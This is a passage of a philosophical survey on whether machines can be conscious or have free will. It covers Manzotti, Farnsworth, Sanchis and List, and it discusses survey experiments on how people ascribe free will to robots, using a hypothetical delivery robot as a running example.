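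In March 2019, Manzotti presented *A Physicalist Causally Oriented Foundation For a Conscious Machine*, a proposal based on the spread mind, at a Stanford symposium on conscious AI. In *Conscious Machines*, Manzotti and Chella (2020) argued that even the phrase "conscious machine" is misleading. An electronic gate does exactly what its specification sheet describes, whether or not it is in a supposedly conscious machine, and the same is true of every other part. They saw no convincing evidence that the whole machine has causal powers beyond those of its parts. They concluded that consciousness is probably not a property of the machine, though the machine may be necessary for it to occur. They accepted that the same reasoning applies to brains.

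They also thought conscious software "hardly possible". In their view, software is a convenient human description of what a huge number of switches are doing. They compared the switches to the knotted ropes that Inca accountants used for arithmetic, which stayed ropes however people used them. But they saw no reason why consciousness could not occur through artificial machines, though they did not propose a design.

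None of these papers says that a conscious machine would be free. That has to be inferred, and the inference depends on how Manzotti defines experience. In 2018 he and Chella described consciousness as all the objects that act through the body to cause its behaviour. Combined with the account he gave Parks, this makes freedom and consciousness almost the same thing. A conscious machine would be its experience, and its actions would follow from that experience, so it would act freely. A machine without experience would have no self for its actions to express.

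In his 2019 paper, however, Manzotti describes a sound as the cause of an effect *on* a body, and he doesn't require the body to respond. By that description, a fixed camera with no motors could have experiences without ever acting, as long as what it saw changed something inside it. This second description seems more plausible, since people with complete paralysis can still see and hear. But it allows consciousness without free action, so Manzotti's later theory doesn't settle the question in his 2011 title.

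### Language models and a robot at the mirror

Manzotti has written about recent AI systems mainly in the Italian press. Manzotti (2024), in *Coscienza artificiale*, compares large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to someone who knows that Caesar died on the Ides of March but doesn't know what the Ides are. A child sees and touches things before learning words for them. A language model starts with the words, and he doubts that it can get from them to experience. He admits that nobody has an objective test for experience, and he rejects the common argument that these systems can't have it because they contain only statistics, since a brain contains only neurons.

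His own theory makes his doubt harder to defend than he suggests. He compares the models to Emilio Salgari, an Italian novelist who wrote about India without going there, but imagines him as never having left a sealed room. That man would still experience the room, though not India. Similarly, a typed request physically affects the computer that receives it. If a body is just another object, Manzotti needs to explain why the request doesn't exist relative to the computer and so become its experience, however little that experience has to do with India.

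Robots have at least some direct contact with things. In October 2025, Il Foglio ran an article by Manzotti about Alter3, a humanoid robot, and introduced it as raising the question of whether and when AI will have a will of its own. In *Il robot emozionato*, published the following May, Manzotti (2026) reviewed a book by Chella about Pepper, a robot that Chella's laboratory has equipped with an inner voice. Researchers put a surgical mask on Pepper and placed the robot in front of a mirror. Pepper produced a running commentary that they could read as it appeared, and reasoned that the mask in the reflection must be on its own face.

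Manzotti thinks it is a mistake to take the commentary literally. It becomes a dialogue only when an outsider reads it as one, and the word "me" shows only that Pepper has identified its body. He says the same of Claude and ChatGPT, which describe their reasoning in ordinary language for their users but, in his view, have no real inner language. Similarly, a calculator can give the right answer to a sum without containing the number 3. By this reasoning, a machine's statement that it weighed its options and made a choice would be no evidence of free will. Manzotti told Parks that the self people credit with their choices is an invention too, so he can't give much more weight to the same statement from a person.

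## Other accounts of free will in machines, 2013 to 2026

If a machine's own reports don't count as evidence, researchers have to judge its freedom from how it reaches its decisions. For example, a delivery robot might have 30% of its battery left, enough to reach the customer but not to get back to a charger. If it recharges first, the parcel will be an hour late. The robot predicts both outcomes, scores them with its manufacturer's formula, and takes the option with the higher score. After running flat on a steep hill last winter, it learned to keep a larger reserve for hilly routes. Today's route is hilly, so it goes to recharge.

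The robot has simple free will by McCarthy's standard, because it compares the consequences of two actions. Most later writers require more, but they disagree about what else is needed.

### Real choices and random ones

In *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, Krausová and Hazan (2013) concluded that artificial general intelligence needs free will to match human mental functioning. They found McCarthy's model too simple and preferred Manzotti's 2011 chapter, which they describe in more detail than its editors did. By their account, Manzotti held that a free agent can make real choices, which are neither random nor the result of external causes alone. He thought freedom came in degrees, depending on how complex the agent is and how much its actions show its individuality. He considered an action that resembles an instinct much less free than one that draws on a causal structure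 formed by the agent's own history. He also wrote that "simple deterministic devices are not up to the task".

By this standard, the larger reserve for hills counts towards the delivery robot's freedom, because it comes from something that happened to this particular robot. A factory rule to recharge at 30% would work like an instinct. It is hard to say how much freedom this shows, because Krausová and Hazan found only conceptual guidelines in the chapter, not specific solutions. They mention automatic and conscious responses among the problems the chapter leaves open, but they don't report whether Manzotti thought consciousness requires freedom.

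Krausová and Hazan also considered unpredictability one of the main characteristics of free will, and proposed giving an AI system a quantum random generator so that it could at any time decide "in a completely illogical way". The delivery robot might then set off with the parcel although it had every reason to recharge. This is hard to reconcile with Manzotti's view, which they had just praised, since he didn't count random choices as real choices. They could answer that the generator would be only one component among many, but an override that can act at any time looks a lot like the random flicker in the brain of the woman deciding whether to go to the cinema.

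Krausová and Hazan's other suggestion is closer to Manzotti's account. They drew on Peter Tse's theory that neurons respond only when certain criteria are met, and that after a decision the brain can quickly change the criteria for next time. The robot does something similar when it raises its reserve after running flat. But they warned that even a perfect emulation of neurons wouldn't establish that a machine has free will, because free will involves a first-person experience that nobody can yet confirm even in animals. They don't say whether a machine could be free without that experience.

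### A robot that builds itself

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, approached the subject as a biologist and set conditions for free will that the delivery robot meets. An agent must have more than one possible action and choose between them by something other than chance. It must also have an internal model of itself, which it uses to predict the result of each action, and a goal against which it compares the predictions.

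The delivery robot fails because Farnsworth also requires the goal to come from inside the agent, and the agent to be a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts depend on the whole for their existence. His standard example is a bacterial cell. The cell takes in raw materials, but its own reactions make its working parts, and some of those parts speed up the reactions. A factory made the delivery robot's parts, and its manufacturer chose its goal. Farnsworth likewise considers the Mars Rover by itself a sophisticated tool. To him, only the rover together with its human design team seems independent enough to qualify.

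He also counts levels of goals. A bacterium that swims towards glucose has one level, because it seeks higher concentrations but evolution has fixed the settings that control its search. If it could adjust those settings according to its own plan, it would have two. Farnsworth requires at least two levels for "deep" free will, the freedom to determine what one wants, and thinks most or all vertebrates probably have it. A modest software change could give the delivery robot a second level, for example by letting it adjust how much weight it gives to punctuality and battery life to complete as many deliveries as possible over a year. Farnsworth agrees that computing is not the main obstacle for robots, and considers the hard part to be making one that constructs itself.

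It isn't obvious why the origin of an agent's body should matter to its choices. Farnsworth is responding to the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that a truly free agent would have to cause itself, which is impossible. An organism that builds itself comes closer to causing itself than a robot does. But Farnsworth admits that evolution, design or chance must supply the highest goal of any agent, including a human being. If natural selection can supply a free animal's highest goal, an engineer should be able to supply a free robot's. The remaining difference is how their bodies came about. Suppose a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a dog. The copy would heal, eat and decide as the original does, so denying it freedom because someone else built it seems hard to justify.

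Farnsworth concludes that free will does not seem to require consciousness, and that fairly simple organisms may have free will if they can learn. He doesn't cite Manzotti, but they disagree about more than a definition. Farnsworth's agent needs a boundary, where its senses turn outside causes into signals that it can respond to in different ways. In Manzotti's later theory, the objects outside the body are the agent, and there is no inner chooser to receive signals. Manzotti would count the hill as part of the delivery robot if the robot has experiences, whereas Farnsworth would place the hill outside the robot's boundary.

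### Changing course at random

Sanchis objected that accounts like McCarthy's are too broad, since an ordinary chess program satisfies them. His own model adds a random stage. The agent first makes a predictable choice. A switch may then reopen that choice, in which case the agent picks at random from the original options plus the option of doing nothing.

If a delivery robot built this way first chose to recharge and the switch stayed off, it would recharge without having exercised free will. If the switch came on, the robot would pick at random among recharging, delivering and staying where it was. If it picked recharging again, it would have acted freely by Sanchis's definition, even though it did what it had already chosen to do.

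The robot in the original example has no such switch and so isn't free, but a programmer could add one in a few lines of code. Sanchis accepts that artificial entities can have free will in this sense, and writes that, as far as he knows, humans are the only living beings that go through the process. It would be strange if such a small change gave a delivery robot a freedom that chimpanzees lack.

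Sanchis calls whatever triggers the switch an "influence", a cause about which little or nothing is known, such as a change of mood. He deliberately ignores where causes come from, so he drops the source condition. He cites Manzotti's chapter without arguing against it, and says that whether free will exists depends on which meaning one selects. Their disagreement over randomness is therefore largely about definitions. Sanchis also separates free will from consciousness before he builds the model, so the model can't be evidence that the two are separate.

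### Explaining a robot as an agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks whether a system is best explained as an agent that acts on its goals, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. He sets aside both randomness and self-construction. An agent has control, in List's sense, if its beliefs and aims make the difference to its actions. The delivery robot has control if it wouldn't have gone to recharge without the aim of protecting its battery, and if that aim would also send it to the charger in similar circumstances.

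The condition about alternatives is harder to meet if the robot's circuits are deterministic. List's solution relies on the difference between describing a system in fine detail and describing it as an agent. Let M be the state "battery at 30%, parcel on board, hilly route ahead". Many detailed states of the circuits fit that description. Suppose two of them are s₁ and s₂, and that

s₁ → recharge, s₂ → deliver.

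Each detailed state has only one possible outcome, but M allows both outcomes. So the robot has two possible actions at the level where people describe it as an agent.

An incompatibilist will object that the robot is actually in s₁ and can do nothing to put itself in s₂. List replies that choice belongs to the level of agents, so what happens in the circuits is irrelevant to whether the robot has a choice. That reply needs support from his other conditions, because List himself says that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another whether or not it is an agent. A weather report that gives only temperature and pressure, for example, may leave open whether it will rain, but this doesn't mean the weather has a choice. The difference between the robot and the weather has to be the robot's goals and its control over what it does.

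List tests whether a system really has goals and control by asking whether treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than a purely mechanical account does. He denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because simpler explanations work just as well for them. The delivery robot is a borderline case. It isn't free by this test if engineers can summarise its behaviour in a short table of routes and battery levels, but it may be if years of learning have made its behaviour too complicated for them to explain without mentioning its goals.

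This seems to make the robot's freedom depend on its engineers' skill, so a better method of analysis could take that freedom away. List answers that a good explanation can be evidence of a capacity without being what constitutes it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But then a robot could have free will when nobody has good reason to ascribe it, or lack free will when everyone has good reason to ascribe it.

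List rejects the link that Krausová and Hazan, as well as Sanchis, make between freedom and unpredictability. His friends can predict that he won't order alcohol at a restaurant because he dislikes it, but the choice is still his. On this view, a random generator would not make the delivery robot any freer. The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied the three conditions to two agents powered by large language models and found that they met all three, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

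List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He argues that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, could still choose and control its actions. He also imagines a passive "experience machine" that, like a fixed camera able to experience red, would have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. He presents this machine as possible in principle but doesn't show that anyone could build one. He accepts that free will would require consciousness if acting on goals did, as some philosophers think it does.

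List discusses Blum and Blum, who argued in 2022 that a deterministic machine can't have free will in the usual sense but can still "rightly and firmly believe" that it does. List holds that such a belief, or even a feeling of freedom, would not settle whether the delivery robot is free.

List doesn't cite Manzotti either. They differ partly over what "free" requires. List would say that a deterministic robot that recharged could have delivered the parcel instead, in the sense relevant to agents, whereas Manzotti doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They also disagree about what causes an action, and would still disagree if they shared a definition of freedom. List says that an agent's intentions make the difference to what it does, whereas Manzotti traces the action to objects in the world.

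| Account | Is the delivery robot free? | Reason | Does freedom require consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzotti's 2011 chapter, as Krausová and Hazan describe it | Perhaps slightly | Its own history affects the choice | They report no answer |
| Manzotti's later view | Only if it has experiences | A free action expresses the agent, which is its experience | Yes, by implication |
| Krausová and Hazan | Not yet | It has no source of true randomness | Unclear |
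| Farnsworth | No | It didn't build itself, and its goal came from outside | No |
| Sanchis | No | It can't replace its choice at random | No |
| List | Possibly | It depends on whether its goals are needed to explain it | No |

### When people call a robot free

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) challenges List's view and contrasts it with surveys of public opinion. It cites Joshua Shepherd's 2015 work as showing that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. In one of Shepherd's studies, a humanoid robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to judge Sal free if they had read that such robots were conscious, and tended not to if they had read that the robots weren't.

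Nahmias and colleagues followed this up with two online experiments on students at Georgia State University. In the first, the researchers kept 324 of the 373 participants after removing incomplete and careless responses. Some participants read about humanoid robots that learned from experience, some about robots with all their knowledge programmed in advance, and some about humans. The characters behaved the same way in every version. For example, one yelled when a car door closed on its hand, and another hesitated between two breakfast cereals. Participants then rated statements, eight of them about free will, on a scale from 1 to 7.

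Participants attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans (t = −12.62, p < 0.001), although both behaved the same way. Those who thought the robots were conscious attributed more free will to them than those who didn't. But the groups were based on participants' own answers, so some other difference between them might explain this result.

The second experiment avoided that problem by assigning the descriptions at random. It began with 474 students, of whom 278 were included in the final analysis. They read that the robots either really felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or only appeared to. As before, the robots either learned or came fully programmed. Students attributed more free will to the robots described as conscious, but the difference was only borderline significant (F = 3.89, p = 0.05). The published statistics imply a difference of roughly a quarter of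 a standard deviation, a small effect and much weaker than "only if they presume the robots are conscious" suggests. The description made no significant difference to judgements of moral responsibility or of the robots' ability to reason.

Nahmias and colleagues then looked at which beliefs might explain the difference in free will ratings. Describing the robots as conscious raised the ratings by 0.31, but this effect fell almost to zero (0.003) when the researchers controlled for how much each student thought the robots could feel emotions. Emotions such as guilt and pride predicted the ratings best (0.37), followed by basic ones such as fear and anger (0.19). Sensations, such as smelling food, did not significantly predict them (0.04). But the researchers varied only whether the robots were conscious and whether they learned, not whether they had emotions, so some students may have credited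 a robot with guilt because they already thought of it as free.

In both experiments, whether the robots learned made no detectable difference to how students attributed freedom to them. Manzotti gave an agent's history great weight, but the students apparently gave it none, though the researchers suggest that a few sentences may not have been enough to change people's picture of robots as programmed machines. The result doesn't count against Manzotti, because the experiments measured when students attribute freedom to a robot, and students can be wrong about what freedom requires.

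Nahmias and colleagues also give a philosophical argument that doesn't depend on the ratings. They think a free agent has to care about what it chooses, and that caring requires the ability to feel things such as satisfaction and disappointment. If the delivery robot feels nothing, running out of battery on the hill again would lower its score but wouldn't matter to it, so they would deny that it is free. List could reply that the robot's goals already guide its choices and that feeling would add nothing to its control. Even if Nahmias and colleagues are right that freedom requires consciousness, it doesn't follow that consciousness requires freedom.
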